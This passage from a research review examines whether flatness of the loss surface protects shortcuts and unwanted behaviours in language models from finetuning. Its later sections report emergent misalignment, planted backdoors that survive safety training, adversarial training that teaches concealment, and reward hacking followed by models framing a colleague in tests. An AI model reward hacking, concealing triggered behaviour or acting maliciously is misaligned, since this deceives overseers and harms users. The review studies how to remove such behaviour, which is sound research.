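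The other proof by Liu and colleagues bears on claim 2, that shortcuts are flatter than intended solutions. A small model has to fill in a missing bracket in a sentence with equally many opening and closing brackets. It can do this by counting brackets, which also works on strings where the numbers don't match, or by combining many random features of the sentence, which they call "cheating". They prove that the flattest model with zero loss has the counting feature, so the intended solution is the flattest here. The cheating solution has higher curvature because many neurons are active at once and partly cancel each other out. But the intended solution is also the simple one, while the cheating solution is closer to memorization than to a simple shortcut such as the overlap rule. The result fits the idea that simpler solutions are flatter, but it doesn't settle whether a shortcut that is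 simpler than the intended solution is also flatter.

### Why longer pretraining can increase forgetting

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can make a model forget more, meaning that finetuning does more damage to abilities it had before. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They finetuned versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before finetuning, the version that had seen 3 trillion tokens (pieces of words) was better than the version that had seen 2.3 trillion. After they finetuned both to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3 percent worse on a test of instruction following and about 2 percent worse on a set of science questions. They found no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens when they ran the same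 experiments with a 7-billion-weight OLMo model.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. They added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights and measured the damage to its predictions on ordinary text. The damage grew steadily with the length of pretraining, and it did so too when they finetuned the models on mathematics, code or questions at a fixed learning rate. Longer pretraining also improved the models, so the loss after finetuning fell at first, then rose once the extra sensitivity outweighed the improvement.

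These findings appear to conflict with Liu and colleagues' result that longer training makes a model flatter. The learning rate may explain the difference. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion estimated the sharpness of five language models throughout pretraining by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two of the models, SmolLM 3B and Apertus 8B, were trained with a learning rate that was constant for most of pretraining and fell at the end. Their sharpness stayed level during the constant phase and rose steeply when the learning rate fell. In SmolLM, forgetting after finetuning increased at the same point.

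We would expect this from the stability limit in the previous section, because a lower learning rate lets gradient descent settle in sharper regions. The same effect may also explain the results for the small models that Springer and colleagues trained. Those models all ended pretraining at a learning rate of zero, but the longer runs spent more steps at low learning rates before reaching it. Rofin and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational. To establish cause, they would have to repeat the end of pretraining with a different learning-rate schedule.

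They also finetuned four models with about a billion weights each at a range of learning rates. At the same finetuning loss, the models trained with larger steps had changed their internal features more and done more damage to their general abilities. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that a step of length $\alpha$ changes the features by an amount proportional to $\alpha$ and lowers the finetuning loss by

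$$\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}h\alpha^2$$

where $h$ is the curvature along the step. The change in features for each unit of progress is then proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha - \frac{1}{2}h\alpha^2} = \frac{1}{1 - \frac{1}{2}h\alpha}$$

With a curvature of 1 and steps of 0.2, this is 1.11. Making the steps five times longer or the surface five times sharper raises it to 2, because it depends only on the product of curvature and step size, $h\alpha$. Rofin and colleagues likewise found that starting from a later, sharper version of OLMo-1B had the same kind of effect as increasing the learning rate. In both cases, more steps overshot the lowest loss and the features changed faster.

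Claim 4 assumes that flatness on the old data carries over to the loss surface of the new data. The comparison supports this assumption, since flatness apparently did carry over in OLMo-1B. There is therefore reasonable evidence that a flatter language model changes less during finetuning at a fixed learning rate.

### Flatter pretraining and the choice of learning rate

Researchers can, however, choose a larger learning rate for a flatter model. In the two-weight network that predicts $abx$, a gradient step changed the output 50 times as much at the sharp minimum as at the flat one, but using a learning rate 50 times larger at the flat minimum cancels the difference. A fair test of claim 4 should therefore try many learning rates for each model.

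Watts, Li and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, with more than 80 pretraining runs and more than 3,500 finetuning runs. They pretrained models of 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens, using either SAM or AdamW, a standard optimizer that doesn't seek flatness. They then finetuned each model on five datasets, including code and mathematics problems, at learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They measured each finetuned model's loss on the new task and on ordinary text, and used these losses to find the least forgetting possible for a given amount of learning.

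Watts and colleagues approximate the forgetting with the usual quadratic formula, $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the total change in the weights during finetuning and $H$ is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. A model should therefore forget less if its pretraining loss is flatter in the direction that finetuning moves the weights. Consistent with this, when 60-million-weight models had learned code equally well, the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1 in the SAM model and by 0.5 in the AdamW model. The SAM models could also reach a lower loss on the new task than the AdamW models could at any learning rate.

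SAM models forgot less even when Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss. They made this comparison in case SAM trains more slowly and its models forget less only because they are less overtrained. Larger learning rates during pretraining also reduced forgetting, as did keeping the learning rate high until a short final phase. Watts and colleagues recommend using SAM only in that final phase, which gives most of the benefit with little extra computation.

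Three ways of making a model flatter had the same effect, which is fairly good evidence that flatness matters. But each also changes something besides flatness. SAM, for example, can strengthen features that ordinary training neglects, as the image experiments showed, and a model with better features may need to change less to learn a new task. The models were also tiny by current standards.

A flat region didn't trap these models, which is the main lesson for claim 4. With a suitable learning rate, the flatter models reached a good solution to the new task more easily than the sharper ones. However, removing a shortcut requires a model to stop doing something it did before, and learning to write code doesn't.

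### Flatness after finetuning

The studies so far measure a model's flatness before finetuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) examined whether finetuning that ends in a flatter place preserves more of the model's earlier abilities. They used much larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion weights each, and finetuned them on four datasets from customers of the company Baseten. Another language model graded how well the results met each customer's requirements.

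They measured flatness using the trace of the Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of tokens sampled from the model itself. This trace equals the Hessian trace when the model fits its data well, and computing it requires no second derivatives. For models finetuned with LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of all the weights, they measured curvature only in the added weights.

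Across 224 runs with different learning rates and batch sizes, held-out loss predicted the graded score fairly well. The trace was a weaker predictor in every group of runs, and in one group sharper models scored higher. O'Neill and colleagues then compared pairs of runs whose losses differed by at most 0.01 nats. The flatter model had the higher task score in 57 to 77 percent of these pairs, depending on the model and the finetuning method. The 77 percent figure comes from 17 of 22 pairs, so the evidence is suggestive but limited.

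The results for general ability were different. O'Neill and colleagues measured it with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, in runs that went through the data between one and eight times. At equal loss, sharper models tended to do worse on IFEval (a correlation of −0.19) but better on the task they were trained on (0.34). Both correlations are modest, and longer training could explain them. Repeated passes through the data often lowered IFEval scores, in one case from 73 percent accuracy after two passes to 34 percent after eight.

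The clearest relationship appeared in a comparison of AdamW, which rescales every weight separately, with Muon, which treats each matrix of weights as a unit. On all four datasets, Muon ended at a flatter minimum, with a trace lower by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8. It performed about equally well on the trained task and scored an average of 9 percentage points higher on IFEval. Across the eight models, the correlation between sharpness and IFEval was −0.71. But with eight models in four pairs, we can't determine whether flatness preserved the general ability or Muon did so for another reason.

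A finetuned model at a flat minimum of the new loss has, if anything, kept more of its old behaviour, which could include an unwanted shortcut. In that respect, this resembles claim 4. But here flatness describes the model after finetuning, and a researcher trying to remove a shortcut could affect that flatness by changing the optimizer or stopping earlier.

### Tolerating noise is not resisting a gradient

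Many language models tolerate a surprising amount of random change to their weights. But gradient descent moves the weights in very different directions from random noise, so this tolerance doesn't show that the models sit in wide basins that finetuning can't easily leave.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured benchmark scores as they moved the weights of models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters in different directions. In random directions, the scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. This stable region, or basin, was larger in larger models. In the worst direction they could find for a given ability, the scores collapsed after a small movement. Finetuning usually fell between these two cases. Along the path to a version of Qwen2.5-7B finetuned on data similar to its original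 training data, performance was about as stable as in a random direction. Finetuning on a less similar dataset of instructions gave a narrower, steeper basin.

The most relevant case for shortcuts is finetuning on data that directly contradict something the model does. Qwen2.5-7B refuses harmful requests, and its basin for refusing them was about as wide as its basin for basic language ability. Chen and colleagues trained it for ten steps on examples of complying with such requests. As the weights moved in the direction of that training, refusals collapsed quickly, while scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. A behaviour can therefore survive large random changes to the weights and still be easy to remove by brief finetuning on examples that contradict it.

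The floor of these basins is flat partly because Chen and colleagues scored each benchmark answer as right or wrong. The score can therefore stay the same while the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. When they measured that probability instead, the surface was smooth and had no distinct basin. A shortcut can also weaken without changing the score. If the two-weight classifier's cue weight falls from 5 to 1.1 while its intended weight stays at 1, the classifier still follows the cue in every conflicting case, although the shortcut has almost gone. Chen and colleagues argue that the scoring doesn't fully explain the flat floor, since the models' reasoning was often worded differently under noise but still reached the right answer.

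They also prove a limit on how much damage any finetuning can do. Let $\bar S(w)$ be the average benchmark score, between 0 and 1, when every weight receives Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Then for any new weights $w'$,

$$\bar S(w') \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar S(w)\big) - \frac{\lVert w' - w \rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A model that tolerates more noise has a stronger guarantee, so this is the most direct argument that flatness protects existing behaviour from every kind of finetuning, and it would apply to a shortcut as much as to a useful ability.

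However, the guarantee covers only tiny movements of the weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use a noise level of 0.003 and an average score of 0.9. The guaranteed score is then 0.61 if finetuning moves the weights a total distance of 0.003, and 0.04 if it moves them 0.009. Noise at that level moves the 7 billion weights a total distance of about 250, so the model tolerates a random movement more than 80,000 times as long as the one that lowers the guarantee to 0.61. Adam's first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.00001 it moves the weights a total distance of about 0.8. This is far beyond the guarantee, so the theorem, though correct, has almost no bearing on ordinary finetuning of all the weights.

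The gap arises because a random step, like those in the loss plots, moves the weights very little along the few directions that matter. In a model with 100 million weights, a gradient step that targets one direction moves the weights about 10,000 times as far along it as a random step of the same length. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) shows that finetuning would do very little damage to such a behaviour if it moved the weights in a random direction, but reports that real finetuning systematically violates this prediction because its updates aren't random.

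Other research suggests that finetuning depends on few directions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that finetuning worked about as well when restricted to a space with far fewer dimensions than the model has weights. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, reached a similar conclusion from evolution strategies, a method that doesn't compute gradients. It adds random noise to copies of a model, scores each copy, and moves the weights towards the noise that scored well. About 30 copies were enough, even with billions of weights. Liang and colleagues infer that a small set of directions with high curvature accounts for most of the improvement, so many different random changes help in the same way.

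According to *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), evolution strategies move the weights 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the direction of improvement. If the loss surface curved as much in the irrelevant directions as in the useful one, that movement would raise the loss 225 million times as much as a movement of one unit. It can be harmless only because the surface is extremely flat in nearly all directions. *Neural Thickets* (2026) also describes a broad basin left by pretraining, with a few directions that matter for a particular task.

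Average flatness is therefore a poor predictor of whether finetuning can remove a shortcut. Removal depends on how the loss on the finetuning data changes along the few directions that the shortcut relies on.

### Would flatness protect a shortcut?

If a flatter model keeps more of its existing behavior when finetuned, it might keep its shortcuts too. None of these studies tests this. They measure losses on ordinary text or scores on benchmarks, and a model could lose a shortcut without either changing.

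The two-weight classifier shows why the usual measure of forgetting misses the point. Shifting weight from the cue to the intended feature leaves its loss on the old data unchanged, even once it gets the conflicting cases right. On the old data the Hessian is

$$H = p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. Its curvature is exactly zero in the direction that lowers the cue weight and raises the intended weight equally, which is also the direction in which counterexamples push. By Watts and colleagues' formula, removing this shortcut involves no forgetting. A flat pretraining loss makes the removal cheap instead of preventing it.

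Flatness could still protect a shortcut when the finetuning data don't contradict it. Finetuning on one kind of input also changes a model's outputs on other kinds, and the same change in weights should alter those outputs less if the model is generally less sensitive to its weights. Finetuning on data without the shortcut's cue would then disturb the shortcut less in a flatter model. The work on forgetting makes this plausible, but the flatter model might also need a larger change in its weights to learn the new task, which would offset some of the protection.

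*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* examines how easily further training reverses what finetuning has taught. The researchers finetuned Pythia-70M, a small language model, on different mixtures of new and pretraining data, then trained it on pretraining data alone. At each step of this second phase, they split the change in the finetuning loss into a part due to the gradient and a part due to curvature. The curvature part became more important as the share of new data in the finetuning mixture increased. The experiment did not look at shortcuts specifically, but its method would suit them well.

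To apply it, take inputs on which the shortcut and the intended solution disagree, and let $L_s$ be the loss when the target is the shortcut's answer. This loss is low while the model follows the shortcut and rises as the model abandons it. For a gradient step on the new data with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\Delta L_s \approx -\eta\, g_s^\top g_{\text{new}} + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_{\text{new}}^\top H_s\, g_{\text{new}}$$

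where $g_s$ and $H_s$ are the gradient and Hessian of $L_s$, and $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient of the finetuning loss. The first term measures how strongly the new data pull against the shortcut, which is what the rival explanation emphasizes. The second contains the curvature around the shortcut, which is what claim 4 emphasizes. When the two-weight classifier trains on counterexamples at a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature term in its first step is only about 1 percent as large as the gradient term. It would be informative to know the ratio in a language model, with counterexamples and with cue-free data.

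A direct test of claim 4 could start from pairs of models like those that Watts and colleagues trained, with equal pretraining loss but different flatness. Their largest models are somewhat bigger than BERT, so the word-overlap rule would be a suitable shortcut. The researchers would do the following:

1. Finetune both models on sentence pairs for which overlap always gives the right label, until they follow the rule equally often and with equal confidence.
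2. Measure the curvature of $L_s$ in each model, since the flatter pretrained model need not have the flatter shortcut.
3. Fit a linear classifier to each model's features to check that both contain the grammar needed for the intended solution. SAM might strengthen those features, which would make the shortcut easier to remove regardless of flatness.
4. Finetune copies of both models on the same counterexamples at many learning rates, and record how much each still relies on overlap and how much general ability it has lost.
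5. Repeat the last step with cue-free sentence pairs.

If claim 4 is right, the model with the flatter shortcut will need more counterexamples even at its best learning rate. If it needs more only when both models use the same learning rate, flatness slows the removal of a shortcut, but a larger learning rate can make up for it. If the models differ only when finetuned on cue-free data, flatness limits spillover but does little to protect the shortcut once the data contradict it. The last two outcomes are more likely than the first, because flatter models in studies of general finetuning adapted well at a suitable learning rate.

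## Unwanted behaviours in large language models that survive or yield to retraining

In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly, is called emergent misalignment.

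A model can fit such training data by misbehaving only in the narrow area or by misbehaving everywhere. Both behaviours are unwanted, but the general one resembles a shortcut because it is the simpler rule and fits the training data while also applying beyond them. Comparing the two is the closest existing test of the geometric account in a large language model.

### Training a model to misbehave narrowly

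Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, finetuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The finetuned model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones.

Researchers first tried to prevent general misalignment by mixing in good advice from other areas, such as finance. Although each of these examples contradicts the rule "misbehave everywhere", the model still became generally misaligned when there were five of them for every example of bad advice. General misalignment fell to zero at a ratio of 1 to 12, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

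A direct constraint worked better. They generated questions and answers in other areas, and penalized the model for changing its predictions there:

$$L(w) = L_{\text{med}}(w) + \beta\, K(w)$$

Here $L_{\text{med}}$ is the loss on the bad medical advice, and $K$ is the average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the original and finetuned models in the other areas. With a large enough $\beta$, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller $\beta$, a model could seem equally narrow, but general misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the finetuned weights.

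The researchers trained three pairs of general and narrow solutions. One pair used a steering vector, a single vector added to the model's internal activity. Another used small LoRA adapters, and the third used larger ones.

### Is the general solution flatter?

Turner and colleagues call a solution efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small change to the model. To measure efficiency, they multiplied each finetuned change by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice. The general solutions reached a lower loss than the narrow ones, typically with a smaller change.

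A model with two weights shows why the narrow solution might need a larger change. Let its score for misbehaving be $g$ on an ordinary question and $g + n$ on a medical one, where a positive score means it usually misbehaves. It starts with $g = -4$ and $n = 0$. Training can raise the medical score to 6 by adding 5 to each weight, which moves the weights a distance of $\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7.1$. If a constraint keeps $g$ at −4, $n$ has to rise by 10.

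This doesn't explain why the narrow solution also has a higher loss. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow model sometimes fails to recognize a medical question, and that these failures add heavily to the loss. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 80 percent, while the narrow model gives it 95 percent on most questions but only 1 percent on the one in twenty that it fails to recognize. The narrow model's average probability is then higher (about 90 percent), but so is its loss (0.28 against 0.22). A reader objected that language models are surely good at recognizing medical questions, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

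The test of stability is close to a measurement of flatness. Turner and colleagues added noise to each finetuned vector or matrix $x$:

$$x' = \sqrt{1 - \varepsilon^2}\; x + \varepsilon y$$

where $y$ is random and perpendicular to $x$. In all three pairs, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution. This supports claim 2, that the simpler solution lies in a flatter region. Because the noise is relative to the size of $x$, the result also avoids the objection that rescaling the weights can make any minimum look sharp.

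However, the comparison doesn't control for other differences between the solutions. If $y$ has the same length as $x$, the noise moves the weights a distance of about $\varepsilon \lVert x \rVert$, and the loss rises with the square of that distance. At the same curvature, the loss of a narrow solution 1.5 times as large would rise 2.25 times as much. The general solutions also started with a lower loss, and the loss tends to look flat when predictions are confident, whichever rule produces them.

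### Removing the constraint

When Turner and colleagues dropped the penalty and continued training on the bad medical advice, the narrow models became generally misaligned. It is tempting to picture the weights leaving a sharp minimum for a flat one. But where training with the penalty has converged, the two gradients cancel:

$$\nabla L_{\text{med}}(w) = -\beta\, \nabla K(w)$$

Removing the penalty leaves only the gradient on the left, which is generally not zero. The weights therefore start on a slope of the new loss surface instead of at a minimum.

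The reverse experiment is more informative about persistence. Turner and colleagues added the penalty to a model that had already learned the general solution, and it eventually learned the narrow one. They don't find this surprising, because the penalty pushes strongly against general misalignment. But training against the general solution still replaced it, even though it had the lower loss and tolerated noise better. The experiment doesn't show whether the general solution's flatness slowed the change.

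Continued training on harmful data can also restore general misalignment after an intervention has suppressed it. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a penalty on selected internal features during harmful finetuning suppressed emergent misalignment for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with longer training, possibly through features that the penalty did not cover. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that when a hard projection replaced the penalty, misalignment did not return in a second pass. In both experiments, training continued on the harmful data, so the loss still rewarded misbehaviour.

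### Re-alignment with little data

Emergent misalignment can disappear quickly when a model is finetuned on examples of good behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a GPT-4o model that OpenAI researchers had finetuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and finetuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case.

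Retraining on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 percent after 35 steps. Health advice is unrelated to code, but correct advice contradicts the general behaviour, since a model that misbehaves everywhere would give bad health advice. It doesn't contradict the narrow behaviour of writing insecure code, and the model retrained on it was indeed more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

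The model with a general weight $g$ and a narrow weight $n$ reproduces this difference. Let $n$ now apply to code. The numbers are invented, and each row of retraining starts from the model trained on insecure code:

| Stage | $g$ | $n$ | Score on ordinary prompt | Score on code prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Trained on insecure code | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Retrained on health advice | −4 | 5 | −4 | 1 |
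| Retrained on secure code | −4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Code examples have the same gradient on both weights, so retraining on secure code reverses the whole change. Health advice has no gradient on $n$, so retraining on it restores good behaviour on ordinary prompts but leaves part of the bad behaviour on code. Both outcomes follow from what the retraining data contradict, and flatness is not needed to explain them.

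Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's internal features instead of its loss surface. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found several that became more active in misaligned models. The most influential, which they call the "toxic persona", is active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. They argue that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that finetuning on bad advice amplifies the unpleasant ones because they make bad advice more likely.

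In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as much as 62 percent and returned misaligned models to near their original rates. If a feature already exists and strongly affects the output, training should be able to turn it down as easily as it turns it up. If so, a model can learn the general solution easily and still be easy to retrain away from it.

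### How far the quick recovery generalizes

GPT-4o had been trained extensively as a well-behaved assistant before it saw the 6,000 insecure examples, so re-alignment may mostly have restored earlier learning. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a "rehearsal priming effect" of this kind. After later finetuning had weakened a model's alignment, a second round of alignment training worked substantially faster than the first. The effect appeared with safety training, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of generated text. Wang and colleagues caution that light finetuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment. Even in their experiment, some behaviours on a broader set of tests had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

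Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that superficial properties of the data can exaggerate the recovery. They finetuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to re-align the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round could misalign the model again.

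In their summary of the results, they claim that rapid re-alignment largely disappears after this correction, but in their detailed results they still describe re-alignment soon after it. The lasting protection therefore looks like an artefact of length, but it is less clear how much of the speed of re-alignment was also an artefact.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

A model can pass the usual tests after retraining and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After 10,000 examples, the rate of misaligned answers to ordinary prompts was close to zero. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41 percent. The original model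 gave no misaligned answers with that prompt.

The two-weight model predicts this pattern after retraining on ordinary conversation, though the remaining effect is tiny compared with the one in the table. The conversations contradicted the general behaviour but did not include the code-like format. Retraining on them evidently weakened the behaviour in that format too, as expected when different kinds of prompt share features.

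Much more misalignment remained when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversation from the start. With 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3 percent of questions in a code-like format. Without that format, the rate stayed below 0.4 percent in every mixture up to 90 percent insecure code. As little as 10 percent ordinary conversation was therefore enough to keep the standard test from detecting the problem.

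Mixing worked much less well for Turner and colleagues, whose model became generally misaligned even when five sixths of the advice was good. This may be because code is easy to tell apart from conversation, whereas medical advice looks much like other advice. Counterexamples in one format can teach a model to misbehave only in the other. The two studies used different models and data, so this explanation needs a direct test.

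### Implanted behaviours and safety training

In the best-known evidence for persistence, Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that deliberately implanted behaviours with a specific trigger could survive standard safety training, as *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts. If the safety data are cue-free, meaning they never contain the trigger, the behaviour's survival is not evidence for a flat basin.

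Adversarial training is a harder case because it is meant to contradict the behaviour. Researchers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, then train the model on them. In the 2024 experiments, this taught models to conceal the behaviour better. A model can reduce its loss on the inputs researchers find while still responding to the real trigger, so even this result doesn't require a flat basin. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a later study of AI agents, found that retraining could stop the harmful actions while the model continued to recognize the trigger. A network may therefore still represent a cue after it stops using the shortcut.

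Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking involved a behaviour that nobody had planted directly. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models learned to hack during reinforcement learning on coding tasks and then behaved badly on unrelated tests. Dubiński and colleagues add that one model remained misaligned in some contexts after further training on human feedback.

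We would expect an unwanted behaviour to persist in some contexts if the feedback didn't cover them. But a flat region of the loss landscape could also help the behaviour survive where the feedback had little influence. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to retrain the model on the contexts where it still misbehaves.

An open model that reliably shows the effect would also help. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open-weight models. Hacking was easy to produce, but misalignment was inconsistent. In one setting, they first trained models on invented documents describing the hacks. Two runs of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, differing only in random seed, then framed a colleague in 65 and 39 percent of trials on one test. Two GPT-OSS models did not learn to hack in that setting. In a different setting, a larger Olmo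 model learned to hack and then stopped during the same training run, so reward hacking doesn't always persist.

### Planting a shortcut and removing it

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, ran the experiment that comes closest to the definition of a shortcut used with smaller networks. They trained models to answer multiple-choice questions by following a hint in the prompt that always pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen option E. They then retrained the models on 1,000 counterexamples, which had similar hints but correct reasoning and answers.

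Hints sometimes changed a model's correct answer to the wrong one they suggested. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the rate was 26.1 percent originally and 70.3 percent after training on 2,000 examples, most of which had a hint. Ordinary finetuning on the counterexamples reduced it to 5.9 percent. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 71.9 to 3.9 percent. The shortcut was therefore not entrenched when the data contradicted it.

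He and colleagues next tested whether it would come back. The table shows the rates for GPT-OSS-20B with three ways of removing the shortcut:

| Removal method | After removal | After 6,000 reasoning examples | After 2,000 hint-following examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 5.9 | 11.1 | 35.5 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 4.1 | 21.8 |

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. PEARL, He and colleagues' variant of GRPO, also starts some answers partway through a response in which the model was already following the hint, and rewards the model for recovering. The researchers attribute PEARL's durability to this wider range of starting points. Their explanation concerns the training data, and they evaluated behaviour and general ability but not the shape of the loss surface.

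The rate about doubled with every method after training on reasoning examples unrelated to the hints, but it stayed far below the original 26.1 percent, so the shortcut returned only slightly at most. About 2,000 examples had originally trained the model to use the shortcut at a rate of 70.3 percent. The last column shows that a similar number brought it only about halfway back after ordinary finetuning, so the shortcut had not simply remained intact while suppressed. This comparison is rough because the training settings may have differed.

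One result doesn't fit the simplest version of the rival explanation. GRPO failed to remove the shortcut from Qwen3-4B, which still used it at a rate of 74.8 percent. Finetuning on the reasoning examples then reduced the rate to 5.2 percent, even though the examples did not target the hints. GRPO had also badly damaged the model, which answered only 25.1 percent of questions correctly without a hint before this finetuning and 50.8 percent after. As the model regained the ability to work out answers, it relied less on the hints. Data without the cue could displace the shortcut in the two-weight classifier in the same way.

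He and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code. The resulting misbehaviour has no single cue to target, so they retrained the model on 500 general safety examples. Misaligned answers fell from 29.5 percent to 3.8 percent with ordinary finetuning and to 1.0 percent with PEARL. After 18,000 further examples of insecure code, the rates were 14.8 percent and under 2 percent, respectively. Models with similarly low rates immediately after retraining can therefore differ greatly in how easily the behaviour returns.

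### Do models spring back to their pretrained behaviour?

Alignment training might not last because models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and attribute it to dataset size. They prove that when a small new dataset is added, the change in how well a model fits each older dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size. With 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data changes on the order of 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

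The theorem treats the model as if it had trained on all the datasets together, so that each one counts in proportion to its size:

$$p = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\, p_i}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a given response in dataset $D_i$. Finetuning does not work this way, since the pretraining data are absent from its loss. Taken literally, the formula also implies that alignment would barely work. If an aligned answer had probability 1 in the alignment data and 0 in 1,000 times as much pretraining data, the model would give it a probability of about 0.1 percent.

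The experiments don't depend on the theorem. To test whether models resist alignment, Ji and colleagues saved each model at three points during finetuning. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. The loss was lower for the later versions in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from substantial (0.227 against 0.323) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model changes more easily.

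In a second set of experiments, they finetuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Rapid loss of the trained behaviour was expected because the negative data directly contradicted it. But the models with the most positive training surprisingly deteriorated fastest and ended up worse than the others. If longer training makes a behaviour flatter and more entrenched, the geometric account would suggest the opposite. The result doesn't follow from the simple logistic classifier either, since a more confident behaviour takes longer to unlearn in that model.

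*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* links a stronger rebound of unwanted behaviour to finetuning data with little variety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes the behaviour's return mainly to examples with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the new targets.

Curvature could still play a part. Ji and colleagues compared versions of TinyLlama pretrained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens and found that the initial decline was faster in those trained on more data. They interpret this as a stronger pull towards pretrained behaviour. But Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to any change in its weights, which would also make negative finetuning work faster. Measuring the sharpness of those versions, and finetuning them on data unrelated to either pretraining or alignment,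 would help distinguish the two explanations.
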